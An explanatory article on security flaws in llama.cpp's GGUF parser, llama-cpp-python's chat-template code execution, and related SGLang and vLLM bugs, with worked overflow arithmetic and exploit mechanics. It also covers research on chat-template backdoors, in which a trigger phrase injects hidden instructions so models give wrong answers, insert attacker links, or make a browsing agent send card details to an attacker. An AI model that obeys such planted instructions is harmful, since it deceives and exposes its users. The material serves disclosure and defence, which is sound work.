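# Security vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, GGUF parsing and llama-cpp-python

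## How can loading a model file harm a computer?

llama.cpp is an open-source program in C and C++ that runs large language models on a user's own computer, without sending anything to a company's servers. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023, and Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, credits that release with making local models possible on consumer hardware. Gerganov wrote in the original README that the program "was hacked in an evening". Under llama.cpp lies GGML, a library for computing with tensors, which are the grids of numbers that make up a model. Models reach the engine as GGUF files. Each packs a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its settings and its chat template into a single file. llama-cpp-python is a wrapper through which Python programs load and run the same files.

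Many people run llama.cpp without having heard of it. Tokarev and Itach (2026) report in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* that Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects use it as their engine. Ollama switched to its own engine in mid-2025, still built on GGML, as Sleeping Robots' *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama* recounts. Since version 0.30, announced in June in Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026), it has again run GGUF models through llama.cpp. A flaw in the shared code can therefore affect users of many different programs.

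In 2024 researchers showed that a crafted GGUF file could exploit flaws in the program that opened it, and related flaws kept appearing through 2026. This was a surprise partly because GGUF had seemed safe, since its files appeared to hold only numbers and text for the loader to copy. Many models used to be distributed in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call arbitrary functions, so opening a hostile pickle file runs code by design.

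### What a GGUF file contains

The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, fixes the order of the parts, and a loader reads them from top to bottom.

| Part | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Magic bytes | 4 bytes | The letters GGUF, which identify the format |
| Version | 4 bytes | The number 3 in current files |
| Tensor count | 8 bytes | How many tensors the file holds |
| Key-value count | 8 bytes | How many metadata entries follow |
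| Key-value pairs | Varies | For each entry, a key, a code for the type of value, and the value |
| Tensor descriptions | Varies | For each tensor, its name, dimensions, number type and position in the data |
| Padding | 0 to 31 bytes by default | Zeros up to the next alignment boundary |
| Weights | Nearly all of the file | The model's numbers |

The key-value pairs are metadata that give the model's architecture, its author, the length of text it can handle and its whole vocabulary. The chat template is also stored here, as text under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`. Every piece of text in the file starts with an 8-byte number giving its length. A list starts with a type code and the number of its elements, and its elements may themselves be lists.

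All these lengths and counts come from the file, so a loader can read a count, request memory for that many records and fill them in one pass. An ordinary conversion tool writes correct values, but nothing in the format ensures that they are correct, and anyone who can edit a binary file can change them. The four parts at the top take up 24 bytes, and 16 of those hold two numbers that the file's maker can choose freely.

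The specification limits a key to 65,535 bytes, a tensor's name to 64 bytes, and a tensor to four dimensions, but it doesn't limit the number of metadata entries or the length of a text value. Even the limits it sets protect a computer only if the program loading the file checks them. Tokarev and Itach treat GGUF metadata as a trust boundary because code that uses the declared sizes without comparing them to the data actually present can read or write outside its memory.

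Version 1 of the GGUF format stored most counts as 32-bit numbers, and version 2 widened them to 64 bits to make room for larger models. This change also made it possible for the loader's size calculation to overflow. On a 64-bit machine, a 32-bit count multiplied by a record size of a few dozen bytes always fits in 64 bits, but a 64-bit count multiplied by the same size may not.

### How a false count corrupts memory

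A program that does not know in advance how much data it will handle requests blocks of memory while it runs. These blocks come from a region called the heap. In C and C++, the program receives a block's address, but the language does not check that each write stays inside the block. A heap overflow is a write that runs past the end of its block into the memory after it, which may hold other data the program needs.

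An integer overflow is one way to cause it. Suppose that a program does its size arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, so that 256 wraps round to 0. A file declares 17 records, and each record needs 16 bytes. The program multiplies to find out how much memory to request:

17 × 16 = 272, and 272 − 256 = 16.

Seventeen records of 16 bytes each need 272 bytes, but 272 does not fit in 8 bits. The number wraps around to 16, so the program requests 16 bytes, which is room for one record. The copying loop still uses the original count of 17, so it writes one record inside the block and the other 16, 256 bytes in total, over the neighbouring data. Real loaders use 64-bit numbers, which wrap at about 18 billion billion. No legitimate model comes close to that size, but an attacker only has to write a large enough count into the header.

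MITRE's *CWE-190*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes an old example of this mistake in OpenSSH 3.3, a program for secure remote login. The code multiplied a count from the network by 4 in 32-bit arithmetic. A count of 1,073,741,824 gives exactly 2 to the power 32, which wraps to zero, and most systems will allocate a block of zero bytes. The loop that followed then wrote its entries into memory that the program had never obtained.

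The effect of the overflow depends on what was stored after the block. Usually the program crashes, as MITRE's *CWE-122* notes, because it later reads damaged data. The overflow can do more harm if it reaches a function pointer, which is the stored address of code that the program will run later. A running program has many of these in memory, and C++ normally uses them to find the methods of its objects. If the overflow replaces one with an address that the attacker chose, the program runs the code at that address the next time it uses the pointer.

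Turning a crash into code execution takes work. Modern operating systems place programs and libraries at random addresses, so the attacker does not know in advance which address to make the program jump to. MITRE considers this an extra layer of defence but not a complete solution, because attackers often combine an overflow with a second bug that reveals addresses. A heap overflow in a file parser is therefore worth treating as possible code execution even when the only public demonstration is a crash.

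### Three routes from a file to harm

A crafted GGUF file can corrupt the memory of the program that parses it. In *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Archibald reported in January 2024 that GGML's parser did almost no bounds checking, and judged that an attacker could run code on a victim's computer by serving a crafted file. The damage happens during loading, before the user enters a prompt. The file does not need to contain a working model, and any application that passes it to the vulnerable parser is exposed.

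**Running code through the chat template.** One of the texts in a GGUF file, the chat template, is a small program written in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops. A chat model is trained to expect particular markers around each speaker's turn, which vary between model families. To add these markers, the software runs the template on the conversation before the model produces each reply.

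Jinja2 is a Python library, and a template can reach Python objects unless something stops it. OSV's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection* records that llama-cpp-python rendered the file's template without Jinja2's sandbox, a restricted mode meant for untrusted templates. An attacker could exploit this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, without corrupting memory or guessing addresses, because the template engine executes the hostile instructions as part of its normal work. The flaw exposes fewer programs, though, because runtimes in C++ render templates in a restricted engine with no Python behind it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that the classic template injection payloads do not work there.

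**A chat template can steer the model.** The template determines what text the model reads, so it can add text that the user never wrote and never sees. No software malfunctions when this happens. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described the idea in July 2025, and Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They replaced the template in ordinary GGUF files and left the weights unchanged. When the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the altered template inserted an instruction with the authority of a system message, which a developer normally writes. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original.

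Across eighteen models, accuracy on simple factual questions fell from about 90% to 15% when the phrase appeared and the template included an instruction to answer wrongly. Without the phrase, accuracy barely changed. The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models in four inference engines, with nearly the same success, as expected when every engine gives the model the same altered text. Fogel and colleagues stress that a system with the fix for CVE-2024-34359 remains fully exposed. Jinja2's sandbox limits the Python functions a template can reach but doesn't restrict the text it writes.

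How much harm this does depends on what the model is connected to. A person can check a wrong answer, but an agent, a model that can use tools such as a browser or a command line, may act on the hidden instruction directly. In one demonstration, a browsing agent sent a customer's test card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs and completed the purchase as normal. Four runs is a small sample, and results varied by model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, one model followed the hidden instruction in 69% of triggered cases and another in 19%. Fogel and colleagues attribute the lower rate to that model often using up its available space on reasoning before it acts, and they do not regard the low rate as a safety feature.

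Criminals seem to have since started using this third route. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. In one campaign, the attacker had appended a Windows remote-access program after the last tensor, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. The template made the model generate a request for the user to run a command that would unpack the program, which did nothing until someone ran that command. These findings come from one independent researcher's scan, and the download count doesn't show how many people were harmed.

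### Who attacks whom

An attacker can harm a computer by publishing a malicious GGUF file that the victim downloads and opens. The attacker needs no password, no access to the victim's network and no further contact with the victim.

The victim also doesn't have to be especially careless, because people normally get GGUF files from strangers. The companies that train open-weight models typically release them at full precision, and volunteers convert them into the smaller GGUF files that people run. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. A high download count is a poor sign of safety, though users often treat it as one. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a counterfeit of an OpenAI release that showed more than 200,000 downloads in May 2026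 before Hugging Face removed it. The malware was in a Python script and the attack involved no GGUF file, but an attacker could exploit the same misplaced trust with one.

Code that gets in through the parser or through llama-cpp-python runs with the victim's privileges, so it can read and change whatever the victim can. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-GGUF-101* lists SSH keys (which log a developer into other machines) and cloud credentials among the likely targets. Stealing these can matter more than controlling the developer's laptop. The report adds that the model may keep working normally, so the user never learns of the attack. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users to run untrusted models only in an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine. This isolates the whole process, which makes it a much broader barrier than Jinja2's sandbox.

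Researchers track these flaws by CVE, a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. A flaw's severity is usually given as a CVSS score from 0 to 10. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that the score combines ratings of how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage follows. OSV lists CVE-2024-34359 at 9.6 because an attacker can deliver the file over a network, needs no account on the victim's machine, and can read, alter or destroy data there. The score would be 10 if the attack did not require the victim to load the file.

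## What was wrong with the GGUF parser, and did the fixes hold?

The GGUF parser did arithmetic on numbers from the file without checking them. In January 2024 the code was in one GGML function, `gguf_init_from_file()`, which llama.cpp and several other programs called to open a model. Neil Archibald of Databricks, a data and AI company, and Francesco Benvenuto of Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined it at about the same time. GGML's developers patched the function within days. Those patches seem to have held, but researchers kept finding the same kind of mistake in calculations that the patches had not covered.

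### The flaws of January 2024

After reading the header, the parser requests one block of memory for all the metadata entries. Each entry takes up 48 bytes in memory, so the parser multiplied the file's key-value count by 48 and requested that many bytes. Archibald tried a count of 0x55555555555555a, which is hexadecimal for 384,307,168,202,282,330. The product is slightly more than 2^64, so it wraps:

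384,307,168,202,282,330 × 48 = 18,446,744,073,709,551,840

18,446,744,073,709,551,840 − 2^64 = 224

The parser therefore allocated 224 bytes, enough for four entries with 32 bytes left over. Its loop still used the original count, so the fifth entry ran past the end of the block. A loop that long would never finish, but the parser stops when the file runs out. Archibald's file held 1,280 entries, which need 61,440 bytes, so nearly all of them were written outside the block.

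This demonstration ended in a crash, because the memory allocator detected damage to its own records and stopped the program. Archibald thought an attacker could do more than crash the program. Each entry writes either a value the file's maker chose or the address of text the maker chose, and the file also influences how the heap is arranged beforehand. That is a good argument that code execution was possible, but the post doesn't demonstrate it. Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_kv heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes the same multiplication and also shows only a crash.

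The parser could write past the end of a buffer when it read a string. It read the string's length and requested one more byte for the closing zero that C programs use. If the length was 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, adding 1 gave 0. The allocator returned its smallest block for a request of zero bytes, and the parser then copied the string using the original length. In the crash log of Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library gguf_fread_str heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), the program writes 23 bytes at the end of a 1-byte block. The flaw was easy to reach because the parser used the same function to read every key, tensor name and text value.

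Three more multiplications could wrap. Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_tensors heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) reports that the parser multiplied the tensor count by 88, the size in bytes of one tensor's description. The parser also multiplied the length of a list by the size of one element, and the length of a list of texts by 16. When Talos tested a list of texts, the program requested 192 bytes, enough for twelve records. AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory outside its allocated blocks, stopped it at the thirteenth. Archibald thinks lists of plain numbers gave an attacker finer control because their data is so compact.

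The parser looked up the element size in a small table, using a type code from the file, but didn't check that the table had an entry for that code. If the code was outside the table, the parser took whatever number lay in nearby memory as the element size and used it both to request memory and to copy data.

Benvenuto also described a flaw that Archibald's post doesn't mention and that doesn't involve wrapping. The record describing each tensor has four slots for dimensions. According to Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), the parser read the number of dimensions from the file, which could declare over four billion, and wrote that many into the record. Dimensions beyond the fourth overwrote the rest of the record, then the records after it, then whatever lay past the block of memory that held them.

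| Value from the file | What went wrong | CVE from Archibald | CVE from Talos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value count | Multiplying by 48 wraps | CVE-2024-25664 | CVE-2024-23605 |
| Length of a text | Adding 1 wraps | CVE-2024-25665 | CVE-2024-23496 |
| Tensor count | Multiplying by 88 wraps | CVE-2024-25666 | CVE-2024-21836 |
| Length of a list | Multiplying by the element size wraps | CVE-2024-25667 | None |
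| Length of a list of texts | Multiplying by 16 wraps | CVE-2024-25668 | CVE-2024-21825 |
| Type code of a list | Points outside the table of sizes | Described without a CVE | None |
| Number of dimensions | Exceeds the four slots | Not in the post | CVE-2024-21802 |

The ten GGUF CVEs from early 2024 cover only six bugs, four of which have two CVEs each. Talos scored each of the five bugs it reported at 8.8 and wrote that a crafted file "can lead to code execution". The evidence in all five reports is an AddressSanitizer crash log.

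### What commit 6b14d73 changed

Archibald names commit 6b14d73 in GGML as the fix for all six flaws in the post. According to the message on llama.cpp's copy of the patch, *gguf : add input validation, prevent integer overflows (ggml/709)*, the patch made the parser check each tensor's dimension count and number type, check type codes before looking them up in the table of sizes, and stop if a memory request failed. It also limited the number of items a file could declare.

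A program can prevent the multiplication from wrapping by limiting the count. It divides the largest number the type can hold by 48 and rejects any count above the result. Because the check divides instead of multiplying, the check itself can't wrap. In May 2026, the parser still had checks of this form on its two header counts.

Such a limit still permits more than a hundred quadrillion metadata entries, as long as their total size fits in 64 bits, even though the file on disk may be only a few hundred bytes long.

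### The same mistake in later calculations

After reading the tensor descriptions, the parser calculates how much memory the weights need. OSV's *Integer Overflow in GGUF Parser can lead to Heap Out-of-Bounds Read/Write* (2025) describes a flaw in this step, CVE-2025-53630, published in July 2025. The parser rounded each tensor's size up to the alignment boundary, added the sizes together, and requested one block of memory for the total without checking whether the total had overflowed.

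For example, in 8-bit arithmetic, two tensors of 160 and 128 bytes add up to 288, which wraps to 32. The parser requests 32 bytes and then places the second tensor at position 160, which is 128 bytes past the end of the block. The parser did compare each tensor's stated position with the running total, but that check passes here because the total is still 160 when the parser reaches the second tensor and wraps only afterwards.

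The pseudonymous researcher t1b4n3 demonstrated an out-of-bounds read in *Root Cause Analysis of CVE-2025-53630*, using a crafted file to make one of llama.cpp's example programs print numbers from outside the block. A program that wrote to the same tensor would corrupt memory, and t1b4n3 was still working on an exploit when the analysis appeared.

The 2025 fix for that sum was incomplete. MITRE's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in mem_size Calculation* (2026) describes CVE-2026-27940, published in March 2026, as a bypass of it. The parser keeps tensors in a memory pool that must hold bookkeeping records as well as the weights. The total for the weights could fit in 64 bits but wrap around when the program added space for those records. The pool was then too small, and the next read from the file wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past its end. The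 developers fixed this in build b8146.

All these sums start from the size of a single tensor, and the function that computes it, `ggml_nbytes`, could also wrap. MITRE's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow* (2026) covers this flaw, CVE-2026-33298. The function starts with the size of one element. For each dimension, it then adds the dimension minus one, multiplied by the distance in memory between neighbouring elements along that dimension. Consider a tensor of 4-byte numbers with dimensions 1,024, 1,024 and 2^42 + 1:

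| Part of the sum | Calculation | Bytes added |
|---|---|---|
| One element | 4 | 4 |
| First dimension | 1,023 × 4 | 4,092 |
| Second dimension | 1,023 × 4,096 | 4,190,208 |
| Third dimension | 2^42 × 2^22 = 2^64, which wraps | 0 |
| Computed size | | 4,194,304 |

The computed size is exactly 4 MiB, while the tensor as described would need about 18 exabytes. When the program later processes the tensor at its declared dimensions, it accesses memory past the end of the block. The loader checked that the number of elements fitted in a signed 64-bit integer, which can hold values up to just under 2^63. This tensor has 2^62 + 2^20 elements, so it passed. The size overflows when the number of elements is multiplied by four to get bytes, a step the check left out.

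llama.cpp fixed CVE-2026-33298 in build b7824. Build numbers rise over time, so this fix came before the one for the bypass, although MITRE's record appeared twelve days later. For both flaws, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes that a proof of concept exists and rates the possible technical impact as total. A proof of concept can be as little as a file that crashes the program, and neither record describes anyone running code through the flaw.

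### Flaws beyond the parser

A perfect parser would not have prevented CVE-2025-49847, because llama.cpp uses lengths from the file again after parsing. OSV's *llama.cpp Vulnerable to Buffer Overflow via Malicious GGUF Model* (2025) places the flaw in the code that loads the vocabulary, the list of text fragments from which the model builds its output. Before copying a fragment, the code checked the fragment's length against the available space, but it first converted the length to a signed 32-bit number. A length above 2,147,483,647, the largest such number, can become negative in this conversion. A negative length is smaller than any buffer, so the check passed and the program copied the full fragment. The developers fixed this in build b5662.

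The code that restores saved sessions also multiplied without checking for overflow. *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes this flaw, one of ten in llama.cpp that Tokarev and Itach reported. An attacker needs write access to the folder where the server keeps its saved sessions, so a malicious downloaded model is not enough.

Ollama's own GGUF loader, written in Go, had a related flaw that leaked the contents of memory. *Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026), a post written by Suiche's AI agent, traces CVE-2026-7482 to the code that converts a model to another number format. That code used a tensor's declared dimensions to calculate how much data to convert, without checking them against the data actually in the file. In the post's example, a tensor's declared size is 8,192 bytes, but the file holds only 256. The conversion reads the other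 7,936 bytes from neighbouring memory and writes them into the new model. An attacker with access to the server could then make it upload that model elsewhere, along with any keys or conversations copied from memory.

This attack does not require integer wraparound. Suiche reports that researchers at the security company Cyera extracted data this way, which is a more complete demonstration than those for the llama.cpp flaws. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

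### The advisory of May 2026

On 15 May 2026 someone posted six more parser issues to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. The full text, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), credits an AI agent from the company Nous Research with finding them in an automated audit. Its timeline puts discovery and publication on the same day and lists no contact with the maintainers. None of the six had a CVE, and the maintainers do not seem to have publicly confirmed the issues or announced a fix in response.

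The advisory rates one issue critical, with a score of 9.1. A GGUF file can set its own alignment, the boundary at which the weights start. The parser required this number to be a power of two but set no upper limit. On a 32-bit system, a huge value can make the padding calculation wrap and send the parser to the wrong place in the file. But few people run language models that way, because a 32-bit program can address at most 4 GiB of memory. According to *GGUF Alignment Overflow PoC*, an anonymous work hosted on Hugging Face, the result on 64-bit systems is a crash. The sample file printed in the advisory doesn't show what the oversized value does, because the file misstates the length of its own key and a parser would never reach that value.

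The other five issues are less serious, though two of them resemble flaws from 2024. GGML's Python reader, a separate program for inspecting and converting files, did not limit the number of dimensions to four. The C code once lacked the same limit, which caused memory corruption. The Python reader instead tries to read about 32 GiB, which exhausts the memory of most computers. The C++ parser also converted type codes without checking their range, although later code rejects most unknown types, according to the advisory.

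The remaining complaints are that the limits on text and list lengths, about a billion, are too high, that the parser mixes signed and unsigned numbers, and that it could divide by zero. The advisory says the parser already partly guards against the division. On this evidence, the post describes some real gaps in validation and several ways to crash a program, but it does not demonstrate memory corruption on an ordinary computer.

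Official records can also blur this difference. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), published in September, describes a file triggering an assertion in builds up to b5693. An assertion is a built-in check that shuts the program down when it fails. The record's score of 7.5 is nevertheless based on the flaw exposing confidential data and having no effect on availability, which is the reverse of a crash.

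### Why fixing one calculation at a time was not enough

Before requesting memory, the program calculates how much the tensors need. It multiplies each tensor's dimensions, converts elements to bytes, rounds up to the alignment boundary, adds the result to a total, and finally adds space for bookkeeping. Any of these steps can overflow and wrap around to a small number. Most of the fixes guarded the step that someone had just reported, but a guard on one step can't detect a wrap in an earlier one because the wrapped result looks like an ordinary size.

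Checked arithmetic would address the whole series of overflow bugs. C and C++ compilers offer addition and multiplication functions that report whether the result fitted. If the loader used them for every calculation on numbers from the file, and rejected the file at the first failure, it would be protected even against overflows that nobody had yet thought to exploit. Build b8146 partly adopted this approach. According to llama.cpp's release notes, the developers added overflow checks to the shared functions that create tensors, limited the lengths of strings and arrays, checked array sizes against the file size, and wrote a test for the overflow behind the bypass.

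The file's real size sets a much lower limit on the number of metadata entries than 64-bit arithmetic does. Each entry takes at least 13 bytes on disk: 8 for the length of its key, 4 for its type code and 1 for the smallest value. A file that really held the number of entries in Archibald's example would therefore be about 5 million terabytes long. A loader that checked the file's size first could reject the file before multiplying anything.

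The parser needs both checked arithmetic and a comparison of the computed size with the file. In CVE-2026-33298 the computed size wrapped to 4 MiB, and an attacker could easily supply a file with 4 MiB of weights, so the comparison alone would not have stopped the attack. *llama.cpp / GGML — Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, an anonymous report hosted on Hugging Face, describes a case that checked arithmetic alone would miss. Its 96-byte test file declares a tensor of about 2 terabytes, a size that fits in 64 bits and so does not overflow. The loader requests 2 terabytes, fails to get them, and shuts down the whole program.

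By the time of these reports, the C++ parser tracked how many bytes were left in the file and refused any read past the end. In this case, however, the parser requests memory before it reads, so the check comes too late to prevent a crash. The report's author classes it as a clean crash with no memory corruption. This would be a nuisance on a laptop, but it could take down a service that loads models for many customers each time someone uploaded the file.

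## How did a chat template let a model file run code through llama-cpp-python?

Security researcher Patrick Peng (retr0reg) found CVE-2024-34359, the template flaw in llama-cpp-python that became public in May 2024. The flaw was in the Python wrapper's own code, so none of the fixes to the GGUF parser affected it.

### From the file to the first message

A Python program opens a model by creating a `Llama` object from llama-cpp-python. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-392* (2026) reprints Peng's advisory, including the code for each step that followed.

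The wrapper first copied the file's metadata into a Python dictionary. If the developer had neither chosen a chat format (a fixed way of marking the speakers' turns) nor supplied custom code to mark them, the wrapper looked for `tokenizer.chat_template` in the metadata. If it found a template, it tried to match it to one of its built-in formats. If one matched, the wrapper used the built-in version instead of the file's text. Otherwise, it passed the file's text to a class called `Jinja2ChatFormatter`.

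That class compiled the template in an ordinary `jinja2.Environment`, which is meant for templates that a program's own developers wrote. The wrapper ran the compiled template only when the program requested a chat reply, so a malicious file did nothing until the user sent a first message. The parser flaws take effect earlier, while the file is loading.

The default settings were dangerous, whereas naming a chat format in the code skipped this step. With logging turned on, the wrapper printed the template before using it, so an attentive developer could have spotted a strange one. But legitimate templates can run to hundreds of lines, and few people read them.

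Peng demonstrated the attack on a small chat model from the Qwen family, replacing its template in an ordinary file editor. At the first chat message, the template ran a command that created an empty file in the computer's temporary folder. That command was harmless, but the template could have run any other command with the user's privileges.

### How a template reaches the operating system

To write out a message, a chat template has to read two of the message's attributes, its role and its content. In its ordinary mode, Jinja2 lets a template read any attribute of any object it can reach, and Python objects have many attributes unrelated to their content.

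Every value in Python, even an empty list, is an object with a link to its class. Each class has a link to its parent, and all classes descend from a single root class. The root class can list its direct subclasses, and a running program usually has hundreds of them.

Peng's template started from an empty value, went up to the root class and looped through this list until it found a class from a suitable standard module. The module's internal variables gave the template access to Python's built-in functions, including one that loads modules by name. The template used that function to load Python's operating system module, which can run shell commands.

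None of these links is a bug. Python programs use them for debugging and testing, among other things. Many other chains of links can also run code, so a filter that blocked Peng's exact template would have achieved little. A public exploit for a similar flaw in 2026 used a much shorter chain, starting from a helper function that Jinja2 supplies.

### What version 0.2.72 changed

llama-cpp-python's *Changelog* lists two security fixes in version 0.2.72. The first is Peng's fix for CVE-2024-34359. The second moved the "remaining" chat templates into Jinja2's immutable sandbox, which implies that Peng's fix had already moved the template from the model file there. The commit log of llama-cpp-python (2024) credits the second change to Sigbjørn Skjæret and dates both to 10 May. Checkmarx, a software security company, wrote that the release also improved input validation, but the changelog mentions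 nothing of the kind.

Peng's advisory lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected. Version 0.2.30 introduced Jinja2 templates, but according to the changelog, the wrapper did not choose a chat format from the GGUF file automatically until 0.2.37. So the attack Peng described probably worked only from 0.2.37 onwards, unless a developer had passed the file's template to Jinja2 by hand.

OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) lists versions as old as 0.1.29 as affected, which can't be right because llama-cpp-python could not open GGUF files until 0.1.79. The record gives no starting version for the flaw, which seems to be why it lists every earlier release. A security scanner that relied on the list would raise false alarms about very old installations.

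### What Jinja2's sandbox blocks

Jinja2's sandbox runs the same template language but checks whether each attribute and function is safe before the template can use it. It blocks attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores, which Python reserves for its internals. The link from an object to its class has such a name, so Peng's template would fail at its first step.

The sandbox still allows ordinary attribute access and method calls. If a program gives a sandboxed template an object with a method that deletes files, the template may be able to call it. Developers can easily get this wrong. A comment in the code of LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, claimed that the sandbox blocked all access to attributes and methods, until *fix(core): correct misleading jinja2 sandboxing comment* corrected it. llama-cpp-python gives its templates mostly plain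 data, such as the messages and the descriptions of available tools, so a template has few harmful methods to call.

The wrapper uses a stricter version, `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, which also stops templates from modifying lists, sets and dictionaries, according to the module documentation on pydocbrowser. Without this rule, a template might be able to change the program's record of the conversation.

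After this fix, the wrapper's safety depended on Jinja2's sandbox, in which researchers have since found two relevant vulnerabilities. Both involve `format`, a method that fills in blanks in text. A blank can contain an attribute lookup, which Jinja2's compiler treats as plain text, so the sandbox has to intercept calls to `format` and check them separately.

OSV's *GHSA-q2x7-8rv6-6q7h* (2024) describes the first escape, CVE-2024-56326. A template could store a reference to the `format` method and pass it to a filter, a function that templates apply to values. If the filter called the method, the sandbox didn't detect the call. None of Jinja2's built-in filters does this, so the escape worked only in programs with a custom filter that did. Jinja2 3.1.5 fixed it in December 2024.

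The second escape was more serious for llama-cpp-python because it needed no such addition. OSV's *CVE-2025-27516* (2025) explains that a template could get the `format` method through Jinja2's built-in `attr` filter. The developers fixed this in Jinja2 3.1.6 in March 2025. Jinja2 is a separate package, and updating llama-cpp-python does not necessarily update it, so a computer with the latest llama-cpp-python and Jinja2 3.1.5 could still run code from a malicious template.

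OSV scores both escapes at 5.4, below the 9.6 for the original flaw. The scores come from different versions of CVSS, and the lower ones are based on an attacker who already has basic privileges on the system. The maker of a GGUF file needs no privileges, so 5.4 probably understates the risk to people who download models.

llama.cpp avoids the problem because its own C++ template engine has no Python behind it. The documentation that llama.cpp provides for this engine lists a handful of simple value types, such as numbers, strings and arrays. The engine can still have ordinary bugs, and in August 2026 Red Hat (2026) recorded one, CVE-2026-18581, in which a malformed template makes the parser fail an assertion.

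### The figure of 6,000 models

Many reports on CVE-2024-34359 said it affected more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face. The number comes from Checkmarx's *Llama Drama*, which calls these models "vulnerable" in its summary but later explains that they are GGUF models with templates and "thus potentially susceptible". Kovacs, in *Critical Flaw in AI Python Package Can Lead to System and Data Compromise*, then reported them as "impacted".

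Checkmarx did not report finding a malicious template in any of the 6,000 models. The flaw was in llama-cpp-python, and it did not make a model with an ordinary template any less safe to open. An attacker could have copied any of the 6,000, replaced its template and published the result under a new name. But an attacker could also have added a template to a model that had none, so the figure undercounts the models that could have been modified for an attack. The number of people running a vulnerable version of llama-cpp-python would be a better measure of the danger, but Checkmarx does not estimate it.

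### The same mistake in SGLang, and a different one in vLLM

Almost two years later, Stuart Beck found the same mistake in SGLang, a program for serving language models to many users. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published it as CVE-2026-5760 in April 2026. SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query, rendered the model's chat template in an ordinary `jinja2.Environment`, as llama-cpp-python had done.

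To reach that code, the template also had to contain a phrase that SGLang uses to recognise a particular type of Qwen model. An attacker could simply include it. The hostile code ran when the server received a reranking request, even a harmless one.

SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC while it was coordinating the disclosure. *CVE-2026-5760*, an AI-generated entry from the security company Wiz, reports that the project merged a fix on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11. Wiz found a working public exploit but no confirmed attacker. It scores the flaw at 9.8, slightly higher than the llama-cpp-python flaw. That is hard to justify because the victim still has to load the attacker's model.

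Both flaws only slightly resemble CVE-2025-61620 in vLLM, another serving program, although The Hacker News grouped them with it and described it as "the same attack surface". vLLM let people who sent requests to a server include their own template. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) explains that a malicious template could use up the server's processor time or memory until it stopped responding. Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620* mentions nested loops as one way to do this. The attacker did not need a model file and could not run code.

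| Program | CVE | Source of the template | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-cpp-python | CVE-2024-34359 | Model file | Runs the attacker's code | 0.2.72 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-5760 | Model file | Runs the attacker's code | 0.5.11 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-61620 | Request to the server | Makes the server unresponsive | 0.11.0 |

Jinja2's sandbox would not have prevented the vLLM flaw. Jinja's documentation warns that even a small template can produce very large output, and recommends limiting memory and processor time. A template in a GGUF file could presumably hang a fully updated llama-cpp-python in the same way.

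### What a template can do inside the sandbox

Sandboxing does not prevent the attack that Fogel and colleagues measured, in which an altered template inserts a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a trigger phrase. Altering the template took fewer than ten lines.

For the accuracy test, the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Each of the eighteen models answered 500 questions with the original and the altered template, both with and without the phrase. Using only the phrase or only the altered template changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points. Accuracy collapsed only when the two were combined, and the size of the drop varied widely between models.

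| Model | Accuracy with the original template | Accuracy with the altered template and the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.6% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |

Within the Llama family, larger models were better both at answering correctly and at answering wrongly when told to. Fogel and colleagues think models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit this way, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest".

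In a second test, the hidden instruction told the model to include the attacker's web address in its reply. On average, models did so 90% of the time when told to show the address openly, 81% when told to put it in a hidden comment and 67% when told to encode it. They never included it without the trigger. In the comparison of four engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), the three models answered 2% to 10% of the factual questions correctly after the trigger.

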